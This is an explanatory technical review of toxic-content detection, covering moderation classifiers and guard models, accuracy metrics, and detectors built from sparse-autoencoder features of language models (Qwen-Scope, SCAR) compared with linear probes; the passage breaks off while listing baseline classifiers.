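# Detecting toxic content with interpretable features from language models: accuracy, false alarms and use in moderation

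## Toxicity, moderation classifiers and the inside of a language model

Websites, games and chatbot operators use automatic detectors to find toxic text, meaning language that is rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. Most of these detectors are separate programs that take in text and return a label or a score. More recently, researchers have built detectors that use the inner workings of a large language model, the sort of system behind chatbots. The model turns text into long lists of numbers while processing it, and some patterns in those numbers respond to insults, threats and hate. A sparse autoencoder, a small add-on network, splits the numbers into many separate features, and people can often name what a feature responds to. If a detector bases its decisions on named features, a moderator could trace a flag to its cause, which the separate programs mostly do not allow.

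### What counts as toxic

Toxicity has no generally accepted definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. OpenAI classifies abuse by its target, so abuse over race, religion or disability is hate, while hateful content about chess players is harassment. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts slurs under the same heading as violence and has no heading for ordinary insults. A plain personal insult is therefore toxic under Perspective's definition and harassment under OpenAI's, but quite possibly fits none of Meta's categories.

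People also disagree when they apply the same definition. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares how members of a targeted group and outsiders judge the same posts. The researchers took machine-generated statements about eight groups and added an invented comment before and after many of them to imitate a Reddit thread. They collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, half of them from members of the targeted group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Usually outsiders saw harm where members did not, though the reverse was more common for posts about Asian people.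 Agreement among all raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Seeing the surrounding conversation changed some labels to harmful and others to harmless.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are an especially hard case, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agreement about them is low even within the community.

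*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that most merge several ratings into one label, which hides disagreement among raters. Forty-eight datasets did so by simple majority, and nine threw out the examples on which raters disagreed. This affects accuracy figures across the field. Some of a detector's "errors" are cases where it matched the minority of raters, and a test set without contested posts is easier to classify than the posts a moderator sees.

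### The separate classifiers

A moderation classifier is a separate system that takes text and returns a label or score for policy-breaking content. The oldest kind is the word list. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderation once largely meant checking for specific slurs or insults. Word lists miss sarcasm and coded abuse, and they flag a victim who quotes the slur. But they let a moderator point to the word that caused the flag, which later methods do not.

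Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. A developer sends a comment and names the attributes to score, such as toxicity, insult or threat, and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each. Perspective's documentation, in a passage quoted on GitHub, describes the number as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that works on raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which makes it harder to disguise toxic language with misspellings and emojis. The researchers pretrained it partly on some 4.6 billion proprietary messages and comments, and for their main toxicity task they used 38 million human-labelled records derived from live traffic.

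Users of the service, which will end after 2026 according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, do not see those comments or any reason for a score. But they can change the input and see how the score changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* did this with a harmless sentence agreeing with a previous comment. The score was 32% when the speaker was "a Black woman" and 3% when the speaker was "a French man".

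OpenAI's moderation endpoint works in much the same way. It takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a 0-to-1 score for each of 13 categories. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public, partner, user and synthetic material. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who set their own cut-offs on the scores may need to recalibrate them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier of this type never receives the written policy and has to infer the rules from examples that people labelled under it.

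Chatbots then created a different moderation problem. People mostly ask chatbots for things, rather than posting their views as they do on social media, and a request can be objectionable without containing any rude words. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a polite request to rank races by IQ.

Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. Llama Guard is an early example. Its input is a list of categories with guidelines, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's prompt or the chatbot's response. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories, and the probability of the first word serves as a score. To train the model to follow the list, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the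 input of some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe".

A black-box classifier is one whose decisions cannot be traced to internal parts that people can understand. Llama Guard is a black box even though anyone can download and inspect its weights, because nobody knows what the individual weights mean.

Since 2025 several groups have released models that take any written policy as input, so developers can change the rules by rewording the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with "prebaked" models like Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues also reported some success in applying Llama Guard to new policies, but the newer models are built mainly for this purpose. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and the content, and it returns a verdict with a written chain of reasoning. The verdict can be just a 0 or 1,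 or it can cite the rule that the content broke. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar model, trained on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules.

Reasoning slows moderation models down. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model took about 8 seconds per input at its lowest reasoning setting and 63 seconds at its highest, where it was also less accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model took 0.83 seconds. Their own model writes out its reasoning only for the policies it rates as difficult. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

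These models give reasons for their verdicts, but they remain black boxes because users cannot see whether those reasons had anything to do with the verdict. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a summary of the survey by Kath and colleagues, reports that models sometimes produce plausible rationales that do not reflect how they reached the decision. Fluent writing also makes human moderators more willing to accept a wrong explanation.

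### Scoring a detector

Suppose that annotators have labelled 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and that a detector flags 125. The counts are invented.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and flags 80 of the toxic comments and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Prevalence is the share of all comments that are toxic, here 10%. Even with a 5% false positive rate, more than a third of the flags are wrong, because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one.

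F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to get a good F1. ToxicChat is a 2023 set of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. On those prompts, Perspective had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. It was usually right when it flagged a prompt but missed almost all the toxic ones, which gave it an F1 of 5.3%. The OpenAI endpoint of the time had an F1 of 20.6%, and a small language model that Lin and colleagues trained on other ToxicChat prompts reached 72.1%. Both services were developed for moderating online comments, and their performance did not carry over to chatbot prompts.

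All of these figures depend on the threshold the operator sets, which is the score above which a text is flagged. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the detector gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one toxic and one harmless text. If the toxic text scores higher in 83,700 of them, the AUC is 0.93. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a moderator works at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms there.

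### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Their values at a given layer and token are called activations, and they form a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries, where $D$ is often in the thousands.

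The simplest way to use activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects them for texts with known labels and fits a linear classifier, which amounts to one weight per entry and a constant:

$$s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

A high $s$ means toxic. If the language model is processing the text anyway, the probe adds almost no cost.

Examining single neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, mostly fails to show why a text scored high. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

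In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where the neurons they sampled typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Most of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features they checked did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

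An SAE rewrites $\mathbf{x}$ as a list of $F$ features, with $F$ usually much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The row $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ holds the pattern for feature $i$, and the product measures how far the activations match it. The constant $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the level at which the feature switches on. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature without a sufficient match is simply off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

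$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

It starts from a fixed vector $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ and adds, for every active feature, that feature's own direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. For one token the loss is $R + \lambda S$, and training works on its average over many tokens. The two parts are

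$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder direction. $R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared gap between each original number and its rebuilt version, added up. $S$ is a charge for every bit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Multiplying by the length of the decoder direction closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the directions to compensate. Later designs replace the charge or supplement it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each one.

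Sparse features tend to be readable because the SAE is penalized for each feature it uses. With millions of features available, describing a sentence about a bridge with one bridge feature incurs a smaller penalty than describing it with twenty mixed ones. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. They found some features for overt slurs and some for subtler bias.

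The training loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so readable features are a by-product. The process also loses information, since the reconstructions were only guaranteed to explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Larger SAEs split concepts into more features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became eleven in the largest, and a single "insult" feature might split in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. An "insult" feature may therefore stay inactive even when the model has registered an insult.

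Templeton and colleagues could check fairly well that a concept was present when its feature fired strongly. They found it harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which for a toxicity detector is recall.

Linear probes and SAE features can both serve as internal detectors, meaning detectors that work from a model's internals, but they are not equally transparent. A probe's decision is a sum of perhaps several thousand products, one for each entry of $\mathbf{x}$, and the entries have no names. A moderator who asks why a post was removed gets a number, just as with Perspective, so in this respect the probe is no easier to interpret than a black box.

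The builder of a feature-based detector selects SAE features and pools their values across the tokens of a text, and the detector classifies the text from those pooled values. A moderator can see, for example, that a feature labelled "insults aimed at a person" fired on the fourth word. This is close to what a word list offers, except that a person or another model wrote the label after looking at examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such label as a hypothesis about what the feature does.

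## Building a toxicity detector from a model's features

Developers of a feature-based detector can usually start from existing parts. Several companies publish the weights of their language models, and researchers have published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for some of those models. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and the few that respond to toxic text are not marked. Developers have to find them using labelled examples, and then need a rule that uses their values to classify text as toxic or not.

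### Model, layer and autoencoder

Each SAE belongs to one layer of one language model, so the choice of model and layer largely determines which SAE to use. If nobody has published one for that layer, the builder has to train it. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) published SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested an early, a middle and a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 models on toxic texts in several languages, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards). The middle layers usually gave a slightly higher F1. The researchers think this is because middle layers balance information about wording with information about meaning.

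The SAE's training data also matters. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. Adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data improved the classifier on every test set except the one written by people. The equivalent for moderation would be to add extra comments and abuse.

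They also found that the texts used to train the SAE and fit the classifier have to match the format of the model's training data. Developers train chat models on conversations in which markers separate the human's turns from the assistant's. Both sets of texts need these markers if the model has seen them and should omit them otherwise. Forum comments have no markers, so a team that moderates them with a chat model has to format each one as a user's message to a chatbot, or else use the base model, the version before chat training.

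### From tokens to one value per text

The builder next runs each labelled text through the model and feeds the activations at the chosen layer to the SAE. The model does not need to generate a reply or run the layers above the chosen one. The SAE outputs a list of feature values for each token, but the label covers the whole text, so the builder has to pool the values across tokens. The table shows four ways of pooling invented values for a single "insult" feature.

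| Text | Value at each token | Last token | Maximum | Sum | Binarised sum (cut-off 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short insult, 6 tokens | 0, 0, 4, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Long polite comment, 60 tokens | 0.1 at every token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |

Last-token pooling uses the activations at the end of the text, which can reflect all of it because the model has processed every token by then. In the table, the feature is no longer active at that point, so this method misses the insult. Taking the maximum catches it, but a longer text gives any feature more chances to activate by accident. The sum grows with length, and here it is higher for the polite comment than for the insult. Binarising replaces the sum with 1 if it exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise, which records only whether the feature was on. Gallifant and colleagues made this their default because it did about as well as keeping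 each token's 20 or 50 strongest features and takes less computation.

The best pooling method depends on the test data. In the bioweapons experiments, taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt worked better than using the last token on synthetic test sets, but the last token worked better on prompts written by people. Although Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, they point out that taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of synthetic text that are absent from real users' prompts. A moderation team with only synthetic examples of abuse could pick the wrong method for the same reason.

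### Choosing the features

To choose features, most builders run toxic and harmless texts through the SAE and rank its features by how differently they behave on the two groups. The simplest measure, used by Qwen-Scope's detector, compares how often a feature fires. Other measures also account for how strongly it fires. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard for chatbot conversations, divides the gap between a feature's average value on unsafe and safe texts by the spread of its values, and typically keeps the top 32 features.

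Selecting features by contrast requires labelled texts, and it picks up anything that differs between the toxic and non-toxic examples. If the toxic examples come mostly from arguments about football, a football feature will score well.

Another approach starts from what the features appear to mean. *Less is Enough* (2026) shows a language model passages on which a feature is active and asks it to describe the common pattern, with "Cannot Tell" as a permitted answer. It then gives a model the description, some example passages from user queries and a written guideline on toxicity, and asks whether the feature could help to judge a user's intention, with yes, probably, maybe and no as the possible answers. This needs no labelled toxic texts, and a new guideline only requires a new round of judgments. But the builder cannot tell from a plausible description how much toxic text the feature misses.

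*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a paper on making language models write less toxic text, uses a quick method to find toxicity features. The researchers ran a string of profane and derogatory words through each SAE and took either the five strongest features or the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then removed irrelevant ones by hand, using the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, which left three to eight features per layer. A detector built this way could miss a politely phrased threat, because a list of swear words leads to features for swear words.

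A classifier can also select the features. Logistic regression fits a weight for every feature, as a linear probe does for raw activations. Bricken and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes most weights to exactly zero during training. The features with non-zero weights are the ones selected.

### Deciding and setting a threshold

After the features are chosen, the detector needs a decision rule, which affects how easily a moderator can understand why a text was flagged. An any-feature rule flags a text if at least one feature is active, so any active feature is enough to explain the flag. A weighted sum is harder to interpret because several features may each contribute part of the score. Fang and colleagues use a weighted sum in which each feature's weight is its contrast score. With logistic regression, some weights are negative,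 so a text can go unflagged because it also activates a feature that counts as evidence of harmlessness.

A decision tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is on and, if so, whether feature 2 is on. In the bioweapons experiments, trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but Bricken and colleagues could draw a simplified one with only three features. They suggest using trees where understanding the decision matters more than performance.

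All of these rules except the plain any-feature rule produce a score, so the builder has to choose a threshold. A sensible way to do this is to score a large sample of harmless texts from the stream that the detector will moderate. If the team can accept a 1% false positive rate and has 10,000 such texts, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. A threshold set on a research dataset instead may produce a very different false positive rate on the moderated stream.

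### The Qwen-Scope detector

Deng and colleagues built about the simplest detector that these steps allow. They used the base versions of two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with about 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and SAEs with roughly 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer. The texts came from a public multilingual toxicity collection, mostly online comments and posts, so the results are evidence about ordinary moderation, not requests to chatbots. In each of 13 languages, the researchers took about 5,000 texts, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean ones to find features and another 500 of each for testing.

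The first step records whether a feature fired on a text at all. If $a_{i,t,f}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at token $t$ of text $i$, the firing indicator is

$$h_{i,f} = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the cut-off $\epsilon$ to 0, so a feature counts as firing if it is active on even one token. This is still a strict test, because the SAEs keep only the strongest 50 or 100 of their tens of thousands of features at each token, depending on the version, and set the rest to zero.

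The second step scores each feature by its firing rate on toxic texts minus its firing rate on clean texts:

$$\Delta_f = \Pr(h_{i,f} = 1 \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(h_{i,f} = 1 \mid \text{clean})$$

Here are three features with invented counts.

| Feature | Toxic texts it fires on (of 2,000) | Clean texts it fires on (of 2,000) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 60 | 0.75 − 0.03 = 0.72 |
| B | 900 | 40 | 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43 |
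| C | 1,900 | 1,700 | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 |

Feature C is the most active of the three and fires on more toxic texts than A does, but it is the least useful because it fires on almost every text. It might respond to informal English, for example. However, the score ignores how strongly a feature fires. If C fired weakly on the clean texts and strongly on the toxic ones, a higher cut-off would separate them well, but this method would not show this.

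The third step ranks the features by score, keeps the top $K$ at a layer as the set $S$, and flags a text if any of them fires anywhere in it:

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{f \in S}\, \max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

Suppose the set contains A and B, and B fires on 300 toxic texts that A misses and on 30 clean texts that A doesn't flag. Together they flag 1,800 toxic texts and 90 clean ones. Compared with A alone, recall rises from 75% to 90%, the false positive rate from 3% to 4.5%, and F1 from 0.84 to 0.93. Adding C would push the false positive rate to at least 85%. Under this rule an extra feature can only add flags, so one badly chosen feature can ruin the detector.

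The last step is to choose a layer. Testing every layer on held-out texts would use up labelled data. Deng and colleagues instead use the feature scores already computed in the search. They find the highest score in each layer, which they call top1-diff, and choose the layer where it is largest. This layer was usually the best one on the test texts or very close to it. A variant takes the best feature from each of several high-scoring layers and flags a text if any of them is active. This helped most in languages where no single layer had a strong signal.

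In English the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models. The best layers formed a narrow band from the middle of the model towards the end. Tests with sets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 features showed little benefit from using more than a very small number. The detector also needed few examples. With only 10% of the texts used to find features, or roughly 400 per language, it kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over the 13 languages.

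These are good results for a rule with no trained weights, but they are somewhat optimistic. The headline F1 scores come from whichever layer did best on the test texts. So does the score for 10% of the data, which means that 400 texts were enough to find the features, but choosing the layer used another 1,000 labelled texts. English texts from this source may also be fairly easy to classify, since Gallifant and colleagues report an F1 above 0.99 on them for logistic regression over binarised features.

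The test set was also half toxic, which no ordinary platform is. A detector that flags every text in such a set has an F1 of 0.67, so that is the baseline for judging scores. Detectors with the same F1 can also have very different numbers of false alarms. A detector reaches an F1 of 0.90 by catching 417 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagging 10 of the 500 clean ones, but also by catching 491 and wrongly flagging 100. The false positive rate is 2% in the first case and 20% in the second. Where one comment in a hundred is toxic, even the first detector would raise more than two false alarms for every correct flag. Deng and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. Their published detector also has its cut-off fixed at zero, so a platform cannot adjust it to get fewer false alarms, though raising $\epsilon$ or dropping features would be simple ways to make this possible.

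They also did not compare the detector with any other method, such as a guard model, a linear probe or a word list, on the same texts. The missing word list matters most for judging the features. We would expect a few highly selective features if the model represents hostility, but also if the toxic texts are full of swear words and the features respond to those words. If a list of 200 words had reached 0.88 on the same texts, the result would look much less impressive.

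The detector is only partly transparent. A moderator can trace each flag to a feature, a layer and a token, which is rarely possible with a trained classifier. But the method does not require anyone to interpret the features beforehand, so the moderator at first sees only a feature's number in a list of 32,000, and someone still has to find out what that feature responds to.

### Features found in one language and used in another

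A feature that responds to something like contempt might work in both English and Russian, but one that responds to the spelling of English insults should be useless in Russian. Deng and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first searched for toxic features separately in each language, then compared the top ten lists using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant ones. It peaked in the middle layers and was somewhat higher and more stable in the larger model.

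They then applied the features they had found in English, unchanged, to the other languages. This worked well for several European languages, including Russian and French, much worse for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. The larger model again did better. Russian uses a different alphabet from English, so at least some of the features must respond to more than English spelling. But they do not capture toxicity in general, since they fail on Amharic.

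Gallifant and colleagues found a similar loss with a different model family and toxicity data from the same source. Their classifiers trained on English features had F1 scores 15 to 20% lower in Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained in those languages. Translating the texts into English first did not help.

A platform that finds its features in English and uses the detector in every language would therefore protect some users much less than others, and the English figures would not show it. Searching for features again in each language takes little work if a few hundred labelled texts are enough. But the 99% figure is an average over 13 languages, so a language with a weak signal could lose much more than 1%.

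### Training one feature to carry the concept

All the methods so far search an SAE that someone trained without toxicity in mind, and there is no guarantee that it contains a good toxicity feature. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, an early attempt to get round this, reserved one feature for toxicity and trained it on labels while the rest of the SAE learned in the usual way. The training loss has two parts:

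$$L = \frac{(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x})^2}{\mathbf{x}^2} + \text{CE}\left(\sigma(h_0),\, y\right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, scaled by the size of the activations. The second applies only to the reserved feature. Here $h_0$ is that feature's value before the SAE discards weak features, $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the toxicity label, also between 0 and 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the two numbers agree:

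$$\text{CE}(p, y) = -\,y \ln p - (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

For a text with a label of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.33 if $\sigma(h_0)$ is 0.9 and about 2.08 if it is 0.1. Every token gets the label of its whole text, so the word "the" in an insulting sentence is labeled toxic. The researchers expect this to average out, since "the" appears in harmless sentences just as often.

The researchers trained the SAE, which has 24,576 features, on activations from block 25 of Meta's Llama 3 8B base model. The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web that researchers use to test whether language models continue them offensively. The labels were Perspective API scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a second SAE on the same texts without the extra loss term.

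The reserved feature rose steadily with the toxicity of the text, whereas the best feature of the ordinary SAE hardly changed. The researchers also counted how many yes-or-no tests on the features a decision tree needed to reach an F1 of 0.9. Across toxicity and the two other concepts studied, safety and Shakespearean style, trees for the SAE with a reserved feature needed up to 98% fewer tests than those for the ordinary SAE.

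The reserved feature also rose with toxicity on ToxicChat, the set of chatbot prompts, which was not used in training. However, the researchers here again graded toxicity with Perspective scores. Perspective misses almost all the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, so a feature that tracks its scores can do well in this comparison and still miss nearly everything the human annotators labeled toxic.

SCAR's detector is very close to a linear probe trained jointly with an SAE. Before weak features are dropped, the feature $h_0$ is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, fitted to labels with a logistic loss. Its name is reliable because the researchers assigned it, but the feature does not separate insults from threats, as several features together might.

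*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examines how much of a concept one feature can capture. The researchers again used RealToxicityPrompts, this time counting texts as toxic or non-toxic based on a cutoff score of 0.5. The best single feature of an ordinary SAE classified 69% of the texts correctly, and a feature trained on labels classified 78% correctly. Removing the best feature from the ordinary SAE did not reduce accuracy, because another feature was just as good. Removing the trained feature lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Toxicity was harder to capture in one feature than Shakespearean style or private information such as phone numbers, for which the trained features reached 89% and 91%. The researchers suggest splitting toxicity into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity.

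This seems to conflict with the Qwen-Scope result, where a few features were enough, but the studies differ in ways that could explain it. Splitting texts at 0.5 on Perspective's scale leaves many borderline texts on both sides, and no feature will separate those cleanly. Härle and colleagues' SAEs also keep 2,048 features active per token, compared with 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope, so training pushes each feature less strongly toward a specific meaning. Nobody has run both methods on the same texts, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

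The label loss can be added to an SAE that is already trained. When Härle and colleagues did this, the toxicity feature reached 83%, with slightly worse reconstruction. The method requires labels for every concept the detector should cover before training begins, and the researchers concede that this becomes impractical when there are many concepts. A platform that changed its definition of toxicity would have to relabel its texts and train again, whereas with an ordinary SAE it would relabel a few hundred texts and repeat the search.

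## Comparisons with simpler classifiers on the same activations

*Qwen-Scope* does not compare its detector with a simpler classifier. Several other groups have compared SAE features with simpler methods, and their results conflict. The most important comparison is with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra compute once someone has collected the activations. A classifier that counts words takes even less because it needs no language model. If either is as accurate as the SAE detector, the only reason to use the SAE is that people can read its decisions.

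### What an autoencoder could add

A feature-based detector that uses a weighted sum is mathematically close to a linear probe. Whenever a feature is active, its value is its match with the activations plus a constant. Suppose the detector gives feature $i$ the weight $v_i$, and $A$ is the set of features active on a token. The score for that token is

$$s = \sum_{i \in A} v_i\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right) = \Big(\sum_{i \in A} v_i\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x} + \sum_{i\in A} v_i\, b^{\text{enc}}_i$$

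The expression in the large brackets is a single list of weights, like the $\mathbf{w}$ of a linear probe, except that it changes with the set of active features. The detector can therefore weigh the same activations differently in different texts.

That flexibility might help with abuse, which takes many forms. Features might also reduce overfitting. A probe has thousands of free weights, so with only a few hundred labelled texts it can fit quirks of those texts. A detector limited to twenty features, each tied to a concept, is less able to do this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected features to help for this reason, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. However, an SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and a probe can use whatever the SAE leaves out.

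### Studies in which features do better

In their October 2024 bioweapons experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained one logistic regression on SAE features and another on raw activations from the same middle layer, using synthetic prompts for both. They then tested both classifiers on other synthetic sets and a human-written one. The harmful texts were requests to a chatbot, which need not contain abuse.

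In a small 18-layer model, features with maximum pooling did as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. In Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million-feature SAE, maximum-pooled features again did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on the prompts written by people. This last result matters most for a platform, because those prompts are the closest to what a deployed detector would have to classify. Bricken and colleagues describe raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy is the priority.

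The researchers also trained a separate classifier on the residual, which is the original activations minus the SAE's reconstruction, and gave its output to the feature-based classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap where features had done worse than raw activations. More surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features. They did not investigate why, but suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate each feature's strength, so part of every feature stays in the residual. The extra input makes the detector less transparent, because nobody has labelled what the residual contains.

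The comparison by Gallifant and colleagues is closer to ordinary moderation, since it includes toxic online texts in several languages. They compared a logistic regression on all the features, each summed over the tokens and then binarised, with a linear probe on the raw activations at the last token. The feature-based classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and the linear probe 0.80 to 0.85, with training sets ranging from a tenth of the texts to all of them. Classifiers that used only the 10 to 50 features whose average values differed most between toxic and harmless texts scored 0.75 to 0.80.

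The paper's appendix gives a different impression. It lists F1 scores on the same multilingual toxicity task for three layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, in its base version and its chat version:

| Model version | Layer | SAE features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Base | 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Base | 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Chat | 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
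| Chat | 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Chat | 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

The appendix also has six pairs of scores for the same texts translated into English. Over all twelve pairs, features score higher than raw activations in seven, lower in four and the same in one. The largest gap is 0.014 and the average gap is below 0.001. These lower scores probably include classifiers trained in one language and tested in another, which would reduce the scores of both methods. English-trained classifiers lost 15 to 20% of their F1 in other languages, far more than any gap between features and raw activations in the table. This suggests that a platform would gain more from labelled texts in each language than from an SAE.

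Gallifant and colleagues also compared features with word counts. They fitted a logistic regression to TF-IDF scores, which count the words in a text and give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The features often did better, but this comparison pools toxicity with jailbreaks and harmful requests. Word counts are at a disadvantage on those other tasks but may not be on comments full of slurs, so it is unclear how much an SAE adds to a word count for plain abuse.

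### A test on 113 tasks

Because a single dataset can favour one method by chance, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Most are unrelated to moderation, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, but three involve detecting toxic prompts in ToxicChat, hate speech in tweets, and offensive language in tweets.

The researchers worked mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model and took activations at the last token of layer 20, where the simple methods did best. They trained five kinds of simple classifier on the raw activations:

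- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a few main components of the activations
- a nearest-neighbour method, which goes by the labels of the most similar training texts
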